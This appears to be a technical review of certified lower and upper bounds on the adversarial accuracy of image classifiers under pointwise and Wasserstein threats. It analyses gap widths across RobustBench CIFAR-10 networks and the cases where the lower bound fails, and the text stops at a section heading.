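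The choice of attack also affects which network looks more robust. The ResNet-18 has higher accuracy than a similar PreActResNet-18 under plain W-PGD (46.71% vs. 44.26%), but slightly lower accuracy under the new attack (25.19% vs. 25.96%). A WideResNet-28-10 by Xu and colleagues moves from fourth to second among the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Small differences in W2 accuracy measured with W-PGD are therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

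### The pointwise results

The new attack loses its advantage under the pointwise threat, where there is no shared budget to divide. On the same ResNet-18 at 8/255, AutoAttack lowers accuracy to 55.54%, and the minimum-margin attack (Gao et al., 2022), which works directly on the difference between logits, lowers it to 56.01%. The new attack lowers it only to 58.54%, and W-PGD's points lower it to 62.28%.

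Le and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on one CIFAR-100 network and one ImageNet network. It was again the strongest attack on both, with the minimum-margin attack less than half a percentage point behind. On the ResNet-18, the minimum-margin attack took 2 minutes and AutoAttack took 104. On the WideResNet-94-16 that led the leaderboard in April 2026, the minimum-margin attack leaves an accuracy of 73.82%, almost the same as the leaderboard's AutoAttack figure of 73.71%. An independent attack thus supports the pointwise reference values, but the W2 values have no such support.

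These results also show that the new search does not always find the nearest error. Under the pointwise threat, AutoAttack lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by 3 percentage points more, so the new search missed an error within the budget for at least 300 of the 10,000 test images. It overestimates the distance to the nearest error for those images, and the linear programme then uses too much of the budget on them or leaves them out. The true accuracy under the W2 threat is therefore probably below 25.19%.

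### Smaller budgets

Le and colleagues tested W-PGD only at budgets of 8/255 and, on ImageNet, 4/255. Bai and colleagues compared their two bounds with W-PGD at much smaller W2 budgets, 1/510 and 1/255 in the l∞ norm. It is unclear how far W-PGD is from the worst attack at these smaller budgets.

Allocation may matter even more at small budgets. Suppose the nearest errors for 100 images lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units. With a budget of 30, an attacker who moves every image equally far causes 30 errors, while one who moves the images closest to an error first under the W2 threat causes about 64. With a budget of 3, they cause 3 and about 13 errors, so the advantage grows from a factor of two to more than four. W-PGD with ReDLR lies between these two attackers, because it moves images by different amounts but does not choose them by their distance from an error. If real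 networks resemble this example, the W2 reference values at small budgets could leave out most of the errors that the best attack would cause.

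## How does a surrogate loss give the lower bound?

An attack can show that accuracy falls to a certain level, but it can't rule out a further fall. To bound the fall, Bai and colleagues use the adversarial loss V(δ), the highest average loss that an attack can cause. Misclassified images usually have a much higher loss than correctly classified ones, so an attack that causes many new errors should also raise the average loss substantially. If no attack can raise the average loss by much, none should be able to cause many new errors.

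### The cost of an error

C(0) is the average clean loss on the images that the network labels correctly, and W(0) is the average clean loss on the images that it misclassifies. Suppose that whenever the attacker turns a correct image into an error, its loss rises from C(0) to W(0). If the attacker does this to a share A − Aδ of the test set, the average loss over the whole set rises by (A − Aδ)(W(0) − C(0)). No attack can raise it by more than V(δ) − V(0), so

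A − Aδ ≤ (V(δ) − V(0)) / (W(0) − C(0)).

For example, suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy and an average cross-entropy of 0.25 on correctly classified images and 1.75 on misclassified ones. Its clean loss is V(0) = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.40, and each new error adds 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 to the loss on that image. If the strongest attack can raise the average loss by 0.15, to 0.55, it can cause new errors on at most 0.15/1.5 = 10% of the images. Adversarial accuracy is then at least 80%.

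Dividing by A turns this into a bound on relative adversarial accuracy R. Because V(0) = A × C(0) + (1 − A) × W(0), the product A(W(0) − C(0)) equals W(0) − V(0), and the inequality becomes

R ≥ (W(0) − V(δ)) / (W(0) − V(0)).

The right-hand side is the *surrogate lower bound*, Rl. In the example it is (1.75 − 0.55)/(1.75 − 0.40) = 0.889, and multiplying by the clean accuracy of 0.9 gives 0.80 again. The bound is 1 if no attack can raise the average loss. It falls to 0 when the average loss over all images reaches W(0), the clean average for errors alone. If the average loss exceeds W(0), the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

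ReDLR simplifies the formula because its value is 0 on every error. With W(0) = 0, the bound becomes

R ≥ V(δ) / V(0),

where both losses are negative. If a network with 90% clean accuracy has an average ReDLR of −0.60 on correct images, then V(0) = −0.54. An attack that raises the average to −0.48 leaves a ratio of 0.889, so adversarial accuracy is again at least 80%.

Bai and colleagues compute the bound with cross-entropy (CE) for the pointwise threat and with ReDLR for the W2 threat. Only the CE bound depends on the scale of the logits.

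### From the idea to a theorem

The calculation above supposes that every new error costs W(0) − C(0), which need not be true. An image close to a mistake might have a CE of 0.6 before the attack and 0.8 after it, when the network mislabels it. That error costs 0.2 instead of 1.5, so the same rise in average loss could pay for many more such errors. Theorem 5.1 of Bai and colleagues replaces the supposition with assumptions about the loss, the classifier and the images, and it concludes that

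R ≥ (W(0) − V(δ)) / (W(0) − V(0)) + o(δ).

The term o(δ) can be positive or negative, and the theorem does not limit its size at any particular budget.

The proof extends the two group averages, C(0) and W(0), to positive budgets δ. C(δ) is the highest average loss that a permitted attack can produce on the images that the network still gets right after the attack. W(δ) is the highest such average on the images that the network gets wrong after the attack.

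Proposition 5.2 then expresses the adversarial loss through these averages:

V(δ) = sup over permitted Q of [Q(S) × C(δ) + (1 − Q(S)) × W(δ)] + o(δ).

Q is the collection of altered images, and Q(S) is the accuracy on it. Bai and colleagues call this a "tower-like property", after the tower property in probability. Under that property, an overall average equals the weighted average of the group averages.

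If errors have the higher loss, so that W(δ) is at least C(δ), the expression in brackets is largest when accuracy is as low as possible. The lowest possible accuracy is Aδ by definition, so

V(δ) = Aδ × C(δ) + (1 − Aδ) × W(δ) + o(δ).

DLR and ReDLR always satisfy W(δ) ≥ C(δ), but CE may not, because its ranges for correct images and errors overlap. The proof does not list this inequality as a separate assumption, so a user should check that W(0) is above C(0) before relying on the CE bound.

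Subtracting the clean loss V(0) = A × C(0) + (1 − A) × W(0) and rearranging gives

V(δ) − V(0) = (A − Aδ)(W(0) − C(0)) + Aδ(C(δ) − C(0)) + (1 − Aδ)(W(δ) − W(0)) + o(δ).

The product (A − Aδ)(W(0) − C(0)) is the cost of the new errors. The terms with C(δ) − C(0) and W(δ) − W(0) account for any further rise in the loss of correct images and errors. Neither can be negative, because leaving every image unaltered is a permitted attack, so C(δ) is at least C(0) and W(δ) is at least W(0). Dropping both leaves

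V(δ) − V(0) ≥ (A − Aδ)(W(0) − C(0)) + o(δ),

and dividing by A(W(0) − C(0)), as before, gives the theorem.

Dropping these terms can make the bound loose. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.15 rise in CE in the example comes from them. The remaining 0.09 is enough for new errors on only 6% of the images, so adversarial accuracy is 84%, but the formula still gives 80%. ReDLR avoids part of this looseness because W(δ) and W(0) are both zero and the loss on errors cannot rise.

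### Which half of the proposition needs an assumption

The easier direction of the equality in Proposition 5.2 is that V(δ) cannot exceed the right-hand side. This holds because the average loss after any attack is a weighted average of the losses on correct images and on errors, which are at most C(δ) and W(δ) respectively. The only assumption is that both groups contain some images.

The theorem uses the opposite direction, that V(δ) is at least as large as the right-hand side, up to o(δ). This direction is much less obvious because it requires a single attack that causes as many errors as possible, produces the highest loss on those errors and also produces the highest loss on the images that remain correct. These aims may conflict. The way to cause many errors with the least perturbation is to push images just past the point where the predicted label changes, which does not produce a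 particularly high loss.

Bai and colleagues construct the required attack from three others. They take the accuracy from the first, which nearly maximises the expression in brackets. They arrange the correctly classified images as in a second attack that nearly achieves C(δ), and the misclassified images as in a third that nearly achieves W(δ). The combined attack has the right average loss, but it may exceed the budget because each of the three attacks could have used the whole budget in a different way. The assumptions ensure that the excess is only o(δ), and that an excess this small raises the adversarial loss by at most o(δ).

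### The assumptions in full

Assumption 4.1 concerns the loss J. For some constant L, any two labelled images must satisfy

|J(x₁, y₁) − J(x₂, y₂)| ≤ L × d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)).

This is the Lipschitz condition that the formula for the slope Υ of V at zero relies on. It restricts only pairs with the same label, because d is infinite for all others. Bai and colleagues point out that it is weaker than the condition in some earlier work, which also limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change.

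The proof also uses a result about the slope of V at positive budgets, from *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*. That paper's main theorem assumes continuously differentiable losses and finite p, so it does not directly cover the pointwise threat. Bai and colleagues state that their version follows readily from the theorem and its proof.

Assumption 5.1 concerns the classifier and the images together. It has two parts, which must hold for every permitted Q:

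- (i) 0 < Q(S) < 1.
- (ii) Wp(Q(·|S), P(·|S)) + Wp(Q(·|Sᶜ), P(·|Sᶜ)) = o(δ).

Part (i) requires the network to get some images right and some wrong under every permitted attack, because otherwise one of the two group averages would not exist. An ordinarily trained network whose accuracy falls to 0% at a budget of 8/255 violates this part at that budget.

In part (ii), Sᶜ is the set of labelled images that the network gets wrong. P(·|S) is the distribution of unaltered images that it labels correctly, and Q(·|S) is the distribution of altered images that it labels correctly. The condition requires the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions to shrink faster than the budget, and it requires the same for the distributions of mislabelled images before and after the attack. Bai and colleagues interpret this condition to mean that the classes are well separated, so an attack with a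 small budget rarely succeeds.

This condition prevents errors from having a low loss. If the errors after the attack closely resemble the errors before it, their average loss must be close to W(0), because the average of a Lipschitz loss cannot differ much between similar collections of images. For the same reason, the average loss on correct images must stay close to C(0). The terms the proof drops would then be negligible as well, and the bound would equal R up to o(δ).

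Taken literally, however, part (ii) is very demanding. An attacker may shift every correct image by δ without changing any label, and the correct images then move by about δ, not by o(δ). We therefore have to rely largely on experiments to tell whether the bound holds for trained networks.

Bai and colleagues did not change the theorem, the proposition or Assumption 5.1 between their preprint of June 2023 and the version published later that year in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They were more cautious about the result in the proceedings version, where they describe the bounds as "asymptotically certified" and add a paragraph on limitations that confines the theory to budgets where V(δ) is nearly a straight line. In both versions, the appendix misprints the theorem with V(0) in the numerator instead of V(δ), which would make the bound equal to 1 for every network.

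### Two quick estimates of V(δ)

Running the unaltered images through the network once gives W(0) and V(0). V(δ) is harder to compute, so Bai and colleagues estimate it in two ways, both using the gradients that the one-step attack already requires.

They can measure the average loss after the one-step attack, which gives

(W(0) − loss after one step) / (W(0) − V(0)).

Or they can extend the straight line V(0) + δΥ to the chosen budget, which gives

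1 − δΥ / (W(0) − V(0)).

The linear version needs no attack. Since Υ does not depend on δ, one set of gradients gives the linear bound at every budget. In the example, if the line rises by 0.15 at some budget, it rises by 0.30 at twice that budget, and the bound falls from 0.889 to 0.778. The bound reaches zero at nine times the original budget.

Both estimates differ from V(δ) by o(δ), so the theorem holds with either. Bai and colleagues compute both bounds and take the smaller as Rl. This is the cautious choice, because it amounts to using the larger estimate of V(δ). Computing both takes almost no extra computation, since the upper bound Ru already requires running the altered images through the network.

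### Which way an error in V(δ) moves the bound

V(δ) has a minus sign in the formula, so an underestimate makes the lower bound too high and an overestimate makes it too low. An error of e in V(δ) moves the bound on R by e/(W(0) − V(0)). In the example, underestimating V(δ) by 0.02 raises the bound by 0.02/1.35, or about 0.015.

The loss after an actual attack within the budget cannot exceed V(δ). Replacing V(δ) with this loss therefore gives a lower bound at least as high as the exact V(δ) would. A weak attack only loosens the upper bound, but it can raise the lower bound above the true adversarial accuracy.

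If V(δ) is convex, its slope increases with the budget, so the straight line runs below it and the linear bound is too high. If V(δ) is concave, the line runs above it and the linear bound is too low, but it still holds as a lower bound.

Bai and colleagues observe that V(δ) is convex with CE under the pointwise threat and concave with ReDLR under the W2 threat. The shapes of the losses make this plausible. CE responds more strongly to the correct logit as the network's confidence in the correct class falls, so further perturbation has a greater effect. ReDLR stops rising once the network mislabels an image, so the average loss rises more slowly as errors accumulate. The evidence for the curvature is imperfect, though, because V(δ) has to be measured with attacks, and if an attack falls further short of the maximum at larger budgets, the curve will look more concave than it is.

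Pixel limits introduce another error into the linear estimate. An attacker cannot move a colour value above its maximum or below zero, but the formula for Υ doesn't account for this. On images with many values at these limits, the line can be too steep, which lowers the bound and makes it more conservative.

### Using more steps

A multi-step attack gives a better estimate of V(δ). Bai and colleagues define

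Rl(n) = (W(0) − V(δ, n)) / (W(0) − V(0)),

where V(δ, n) is the average loss after n steps of W-PGD, their repeated version of the one-step attack. Computing Rl(5) takes about 5 times as long as computing the one-step bound, and Rl(50) takes about 50 times as long. On a WideResNet-70-16, this suggests roughly 7 seconds per 100 images for Rl(5) and 73 seconds for Rl(50), still far less than AutoAttack needs. Under the W2 threat, however, computing Rl(50) with ReDLR means running the same kind of 50-step attack that supplies the reference accuracy, so the speed advantage disappears.

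The extra steps can move the bound up or down. The following two cases differ only in the straight line. In both, the loss is CE, the exact V(δ) is 0.55 and the attacks perform equally well. The numbers continue the earlier example and do not come from an experiment.

| Shape of V(δ) | Straight line | Loss after 1 step | Rl | Loss after 5 steps | Rl(5) | Bound with exact V(δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
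| Convex | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.904 | 0.545 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Concave | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.867 | 0.545 | 0.893 | 0.889 |

In the convex case, both quick estimates are too low, so even the smaller version of the bound is too high. The extra steps lower it. In the concave case, the line overestimates V(δ), which makes Rl lower than necessary, and the extra steps raise it.

As a rule of thumb, Bai and colleagues suggest comparing Rl with Rl(5). They take close values as a sign that the linear approximation works well. If the values differ significantly, they would use Rl(5) and perhaps compare it with Rl(10).

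The rule is sensible for the convex case, where the extra steps correct a bound that is too high. It is riskier in the concave case, where the one-step bound has a margin of safety that a user gives up by switching to Rl(5). The margin matters because any bound computed from an attack's loss is at least as high as the one computed from the exact V(δ). Close agreement between Rl and Rl(5) is also limited evidence, since W-PGD could miss much of the possible loss after five steps as well as after one.

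Using a proven upper limit on V(δ) would avoid underestimating it. Assumption 4.1 already provides one, because under it no attack can raise the average loss by more than Lδ. But L must cover the steepest change in the loss between any two possible images, while Υ depends only on the gradients at the test images, so Lδ can be far larger than the actual rise. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) note in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* that limits of this kind are often loose, and they propose a tighter one. Even with such a limit, the o(δ) in Proposition 5.2 would remain, because new errors might require a smaller rise in loss than W(0) − C(0).

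## How wide is the gap on trained networks, and does architecture explain it?

Bai and colleagues computed both bounds for about eighty networks from the RobustBench library. The gap width, Ru minus Rl, ranges from less than 0.01 to 0.21. It is usually small under the pointwise threat and much larger under the distributional one. Large networks tend to have narrower gaps than small ones, but the gap also varies a lot among networks with the same architecture, so architecture explains at most part of it.

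### The networks and the settings

The study covers eight settings on the CIFAR-10 test set: pointwise and W2 threats, each under the l∞ and l2 norms, with two budgets per norm. Bai and colleagues used cross-entropy for the pointwise bounds and ReDLR for the distributional ones. They chose much smaller budgets for the W2 threat because it is stronger, so the gap widths for the two kinds of threat were computed at different budgets.

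They took the networks for the l∞ and l2 threats from the matching RobustBench collections. They report 60 l∞ networks and 20 l2 networks in the text, but their tables list 61 and 19. The tables leave out ordinarily trained networks, which have no accuracy left under attack, and one network with blocks that solve a differential equation. The results therefore apply to networks trained to withstand attacks.

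RobustBench labels each network with the first author, the year, a word from the paper's title and often the architecture, as in Pang2022Robustness_WRN28_10. WRN-28-10 is WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times as many channels as the basic design. Readers can match Bai and colleagues' figures for individual networks with the leaderboard. For example, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 from October 2020 with 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% under attack, and Bai and colleagues give 91.10% and 65.88% for Gowal2020Uncovering_70_16_extra.

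### Computation times

Bai and colleagues timed AutoAttack and their two bounds on batches of 100 images, at a pointwise l∞ budget of 8/255. They averaged the times over networks with the same architecture.

| Architecture | AutoAttack (seconds) | Both bounds (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 197 | 0.52 | 380 |
| ResNet-18 | 175 | 0.49 | 360 |
| ResNet-50 | 271 | 0.17 | 1,590 |
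| WRN-28-10 | 401 | 0.55 | 730 |
| WRN-34-10 | 456 | 0.53 | 860 |
| WRN-70-16 | 2,369 | 1.46 | 1,620 |

At these rates, computing the bounds for all 10,000 test images takes about 50 seconds on a ResNet-18 and two and a half minutes on a WRN-70-16. AutoAttack takes about five hours on the ResNet-18.

The speed ratios are only a rough guide. The bounds take 0.17 seconds on a ResNet-50 and 0.49 on the smaller ResNet-18, although AutoAttack is slower on the ResNet-50. Times this short probably include a good deal of fixed overhead, such as loading the data. The speedup is also largest against AutoAttack. The 50-step attacks that supplied the reference accuracy in all eight settings of the gap study were only about 50 times slower than the bounds.

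A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of the image, so a larger image means more computation in the later layers as well as the first. For these networks, Bai and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in arguing that the bounds still take little compute on larger images because image size affects only the first layer and the number of classes only the last.

### Gap widths

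Bai and colleagues report how far each bound lies from the reference value of R. Adding the two distances gives the gap width for each network.

| Threat | Norm | Budget | Narrowest | Median | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | l2 | 1/8 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Pointwise | l2 | 1/4 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Pointwise | l∞ | 2/255 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Pointwise | l∞ | 4/255 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.104 |
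| W2 | l2 | 1/32 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.090 |
| W2 | l2 | 1/16 | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.138 |
| W2 | l∞ | 1/510 | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.138 |
| W2 | l∞ | 1/255 | 0.053 | 0.136 | 0.210 |

Under the pointwise l∞ threat at 4/255, Huang2022Revisiting_WRN-A4 has the narrowest gap (0.029), followed by a WRN-34-15 labelled Sridhar2021 (0.030) and Huang2021Exploring (0.032). Pang2020Boosting has the widest gap (0.104).

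Multiplying by clean accuracy converts these widths to percentage points. The Addepalli2021 ResNet-18 has the widest gap in the study, under the W2 threat at 1/255. Its clean accuracy is 80.23% and its bounds on R are 0.763 and 0.974, so its adversarial accuracy is between 61.2% and 78.1%. Its accuracy under the 50-step attack is 76.5%. Wang2020Improving has one of the narrowest gaps in the same setting. Its adversarial accuracy is between 82.0% and 86.6%, and its accuracy under the attack is 83.6%.

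Whether a gap is wide enough to matter depends on how much accuracy the attack removes. The medians at the larger budget for each threat are as follows.

| Threat | Norm and budget | Relative accuracy lost (1 − R) | Upper bound above R by | Lower bound below R by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | l2, 1/4 | 0.066 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Pointwise | l∞, 4/255 | 0.139 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| W2 | l2, 1/16 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
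| W2 | l∞, 1/255 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.117 |

Under the pointwise threats, the median gap is less than half as wide as the median loss of relative accuracy. Under the W2 threats, it is three to five times as wide as the median loss, so a user who knows only the two bounds can't tell whether accuracy has fallen a little or a lot.

This affects whether the bounds can distinguish one network from another. In the pointwise l∞ setting at 4/255, the WRN-70-16 labelled Wang2023Better has a lower bound of 0.887 on R, and 32 of the other 60 networks have upper bounds below that. If the lower bound holds, two quick calculations are enough to show that this network keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy than any one of those 32.

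No such comparison is possible under the W2 threat. At 1/255 in the l∞ norm, the highest lower bound of any network is 0.937 and the lowest upper bound is 0.969, so the intervals of all 61 networks overlap. The reference values range only from 0.937 to 0.978, a spread smaller than the narrowest gap. The same is true in the other three W2 settings.

The reference attack does not affect the width of the gap, because neither bound uses it, but it does affect how the gap is divided into an upper and a lower part. If the true R is 0.03 below the reference value, the upper bound is 0.03 looser than it appears and the lower bound is 0.03 tighter. This is a serious concern under the W2 threat, where Le and colleagues later found much stronger attacks than the reference.

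Bai and colleagues' comparison with another attack also shows that their reference can be too high. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. It fooled the network on all of them, with a root mean square perturbation size of 0.000711 in the l∞ norm. An attacker with a W2 budget of that size can therefore reduce accuracy on these images to zero. With the same budget, Bai and colleagues' 50-step attack left accuracy at 6.6%. Their attack took about 50 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for Carlini–Wagner, though it also ran on a newer graphics processor.

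On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Bai and colleagues tested the bounds only with the l∞ norm because RobustBench had no l2 networks for these datasets. They present the results as graphs and report the same pattern as on CIFAR-10, with pointwise bounds close to the reference and W2 bounds whose tightness depends on the network. Using the loss after five steps instead of one markedly improved the W2 lower bound.

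### Networks with the same architecture

If architecture determined the gap width, networks with the same architecture should have similar gaps. The widths vary most under the W2 threat with an l∞ budget of 1/255, so that is the best setting for checking this. The following table covers five common architectures and includes only networks whose labels name the architecture. The 18-layer group combines ResNet-18 with the closely related PreActResNet-18 because the labels do not always distinguish them.

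| Architecture | Networks | Narrowest | Median | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNets | 7 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.210 |
| WRN-28-10 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.208 |
| WRN-34-10 | 4 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| WRN-34-20 | 3 | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| WRN-70-16 | 8 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.152 |

The gap widths of the five WRN-28-10 networks range from 0.125 (Wang2023Better) to 0.208 (Pang2022Robustness). This difference of 0.083 is almost twice the difference between the median widths of the 18-layer networks and the WRN-70-16s. Wang2020Improving has a width of 0.053, and its label doesn't name an architecture. If it is also a WRN-28-10, the range would almost double.

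Architecture accounts for some of the variation. Differences between the five groups make up 44% of the variance in width among these 27 networks, whereas randomly sorting the same networks into groups of the same sizes would give about 15% on average. But the groups also differ in how developers trained the networks. For example, developers may train the largest architectures only with their best methods, and the training would then cause some of the difference that appears to come from architecture.

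### The same training recipe at different sizes

Several teams trained two or three sizes of network with what appears to be the same recipe. Comparing sizes within a team avoids most differences in training, although networks with the same label may still differ in details such as the number of training steps. Each row below lists the network sizes in ascending order and the gap widths in the same order.

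| Recipe | Sizes | W2, 1/255 | Pointwise, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli2021 | ResNet-18, WRN-34 | 0.210, 0.145 | 0.079, 0.077 |
| Addepalli2022 | ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 | 0.168, 0.117 | 0.064, 0.049 |
| Gowal2021 | 18-layer ResNet, WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 | 0.168, 0.140, 0.126 | 0.050, 0.052, 0.043 |
| Pang2022 | WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 | 0.208, 0.152 | 0.055, 0.056 |
| Rebuffi2021 | WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16, WRN-106-16 | 0.155, 0.118, 0.129 | 0.055, 0.052, 0.052 |
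| Gowal2020 | WRN-34-20, WRN-70-16 | 0.139, 0.114 | 0.054, 0.043 |
| Gowal2020, extra data | WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 | 0.137, 0.128 | 0.044, 0.033 |
| Jia2022 | WRN-34-10, WRN-70-16 | 0.135, 0.131 | 0.054, 0.049 |
| Wang2023 | WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 | 0.125, 0.120 | 0.041, 0.040 |
| Debenedetti2022 | XCiT-S12, XCiT-M12, XCiT-L12 | 0.153, 0.096, 0.124 | 0.056, 0.043, 0.040 |
| Cui2020 | WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 | 0.107, 0.121 | 0.052, 0.052 |
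| Chen2021LTD | WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 | 0.120, 0.174 | 0.062, 0.080 |

With ten of the twelve recipes, the largest network has a narrower W2 gap than the smallest. The reduction ranges from negligible (for example, Jia2022 and Wang2023) to substantial (for example, Addepalli2021 and Pang2022). In the two exceptions, the larger network is twice as wide as the smaller one but no deeper. Two cases are too few to conclude that extra width widens the gap while extra depth narrows it, especially as the increase for one of them, Cui2020, is small.

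The XCiT networks are transformers, which use attention to combine information from across the whole image. Their gaps are within the range of the convolutional networks' gaps, and the medium-sized XCiT has the narrowest W2 gap of the three. Switching from convolutions to attention therefore has no obvious effect of its own on the gap, at least with this one recipe.

Changing the architecture has the most striking effect with Sehwag2021Proxy. With this recipe, an 18-layer ResNet has a W2 gap of 0.152, while a ResNeSt-152 has a gap of 0.082. A ResNeSt is a residual network that uses attention to weigh groups of its channels against each other. The ResNeSt-152 is also much deeper, so the difference could come from its depth or its design.

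Changing the training data can matter just as much. Rade2021Helper includes two 18-layer networks, one trained with extra images from a generative model and the other with extra real images. Their W2 gaps are 0.200 and 0.132, a slightly larger difference than between the two Addepalli2021 networks. But the effect isn't uniform. Among the Gowal2020 WRN-70-16s, the one trained with extra data has the wider gap, 0.128 compared with 0.114.

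The evidence for an effect of size is weaker for the l2 networks, because few recipes come in several sizes. Under the W2 threat at 1/16, the gap for the Rebuffi2021 networks is 0.119 for the 18-layer ResNet, 0.098 for the WRN-28-10 and 0.102 for the WRN-70-16. The gaps for the two Wang2023 networks differ by less than 0.001.

### Where the differences come from

The gap width is the loss that the lower bound allows, 1 − Rl, minus the loss that the one-step attack causes, 1 − Ru. Under the W2 threat at an l∞ budget of 1/255, 1 − Ru ranges only from 0.009 to 0.031 across the networks, while 1 − Rl ranges from 0.063 to 0.237. Almost all the variation in width must therefore come from the lower bound.

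Under the pointwise threat at 4/255, a network that loses more accuracy after one step usually has a lower Rl too. The gaps are therefore fairly similar even when the networks differ considerably in robustness.

In the straight-line version of the lower bound,

1 − Rl = δΥ / (W(0) − V(0)).

The numerator grows with the size of the gradients. The denominator compares the average loss on errors with the average over all images, so it depends on how confidently the network classifies both groups. Training can change either quantity without changing the number of images that an attacker can turn into errors. This could plausibly explain the differences between recipes, but it is an interpretation. The values of Υ, V(0) and W(0) for each network would allow a direct test, but Bai and colleagues do not publish them.

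The tables allow an indirect test of the straight line: if it is accurate, doubling the budget should double 1 − Rl. Under the pointwise l∞ threat, raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 multiplies 1 − Rl by 2.01 to 2.25, depending on the network. The straight line therefore describes the pointwise lower bounds well, and the ratio of Υ to W(0) − V(0) largely determines them.

The W2 figures fit less well. Doubling the budget from 1/510 to 1/255 multiplies 1 − Rl by only 1.4 to 1.6 for all 61 networks. For the Addepalli2021 ResNet-18, it rises from 0.154 to 0.237, whereas doubling would give 0.308. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of Rl as the smaller of two values, one from the straight line and one from the loss after the attack. If V(δ) is concave here, as Bai and colleagues observe, the straight line sets the bound at both budgets, so 1 − Rl would have to double exactly.

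The W2 tables may contain only the version based on the loss after the attack. If so, and if V(δ) is concave, the gap under the stated definition would be wider than reported, at least 0.28 instead of 0.21 for this network. The other possibility is that V(δ) is not concave at very small budgets. Either way, the straight-line formula is only a rough guide to the W2 widths. Large gradients still raise the loss after a single step, and a small W(0) − V(0) still magnifies the effect because both versions divide by it.

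### How training could change the ratio

We first consider the pointwise threat with cross-entropy loss. Suppose a two-class linear network classifies ten images. On nine of them, the correct logit exceeds the wrong one by 3, and on the tenth it is lower by 1. One unit of budget can reduce the difference by 1. With a budget of 1, the attacker cannot cause any new errors, so R is 1.

The average cross-entropy is 0.049 on the correct images and 1.313 on the error, which gives V(0) = 0.175 and W(0) − V(0) = 1.138. The slope Υ is 0.116. The straight-line bound is therefore 1 − 0.116/1.138 = 0.90.

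Dividing all the logits by three doesn't change the network's answer to any image, so R is still 1. But the network is less confident, W(0) − V(0) falls to 0.504, and Υ falls only to 0.100. The straight-line bound is now 0.80, so the gap is wider even though the same attacks succeed. A difference in confidence between two training recipes could have the same effect.

Multiplying the logits on every image by the same factor does not affect ReDLR, but differences in logit scale between images do affect its gradient. If the logits are (5, 3, 1) on one image and (1, 0.6, 0.2) on another, with the first class correct, ReDLR is −0.5 on both, but a given small change in the logits changes it five times as much on the second image. If the pixels affect the logits equally on both images, the gradient is also five times as large on the second.

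Such differences matter under the W2 threat because Υ is the root mean square of the gradient norms, which gives extra weight to the largest. Suppose one network has a gradient norm of 2 on all ten test images, and another has a norm of 1 on nine of them and 11 on the tenth. Both average 2, so the pointwise Υ is the same, but the W2 value is 2 for the first network and √13, or about 3.6, for the second. The straight-line version of the lower bound would allow for 1.8 times as much lost accuracy in the second network, even if the steep image accounts for at most one new error.

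A network could therefore have a wide gap under one threat and a narrow one under the other. Of the 61 l∞ networks, Pang2020Boosting has the widest pointwise gap at 4/255 (0.104) and the narrowest W2 gap at 1/255 (0.053). Gradients of similar size on most images would help to explain this, but so might the change of loss, since the pointwise bounds use cross-entropy and the W2 bounds use ReDLR. Computing both bounds with both losses would separate the two explanations. By contrast, Huang2022Revisiting_WRN-A4 has a narrow gap under both threats, and Zhang2020Geometry has a wide one under both.

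### Tight lower bounds and loose upper bounds

Networks whose reference value R is close to the lower bound often have a loose upper bound. Under the W2 threat at 1/255, the upper bound exceeds R by an average of 0.026 for the ten networks with the smallest distance between R and the lower bound, compared with 0.015 for the ten with the largest distance.

| Network | Lower bound below R by | Upper bound above R by |
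|---|---|---|
| Wang2020Improving | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Zhang2020Attacks | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Chen2020Adversarial | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Zhang2020Geometry | 0.184 | 0.007 |
| Rade2021Helper_R18_ddpm | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| Pang2022Robustness_WRN28_10 | 0.199 | 0.010 |

Pang2020Boosting is an exception. Its upper bound is only 0.020 above R, although its lower bound is just 0.033 below R. Under the pointwise threat at 4/255, both of its bounds are unusually loose.

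Some of the pattern may be an artefact of the reference attack. Where the attack performs poorly, R is too high, which makes the upper bound look tighter and the lower bound look looser than they are. Differences in attack quality between networks would therefore produce the same pattern even if the bounds were equally good on every network.

Weak gradients at the unaltered images are another possible explanation. They make the one-step attack less effective, which moves the upper bound further above the true value. They also reduce the estimated rise in the loss, which moves the lower bound up toward the true value. Wang2020Improving, Zhang2020Attacks and the ResNeSt-152 fit this description. A single step lowers their relative accuracy by about 0.01, less than for any other network in the l∞ collection, while 50 steps lower it by between 0.033 and 0.050. Their gaps are among the five narrowest,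 but the one-step attack causes only about a quarter of the accuracy loss that the 50-step attack causes. On networks like these, a narrow gap may mean that the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how much an attacker can lower accuracy.

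## Is the lower bound really below the true adversarial accuracy?

The lower bound is sometimes above the true adversarial accuracy. Under the pointwise threat, every published lower bound is below the reference accuracy at small budgets, but Bai and colleagues report that some bounds fail at 8/255. Under the W2 threat, the bound can fail even at the small budgets for which they recommend it. Their published accuracies show that at least five of the W2 lower bounds are too high.

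### Crossings at a pointwise budget of 8/255
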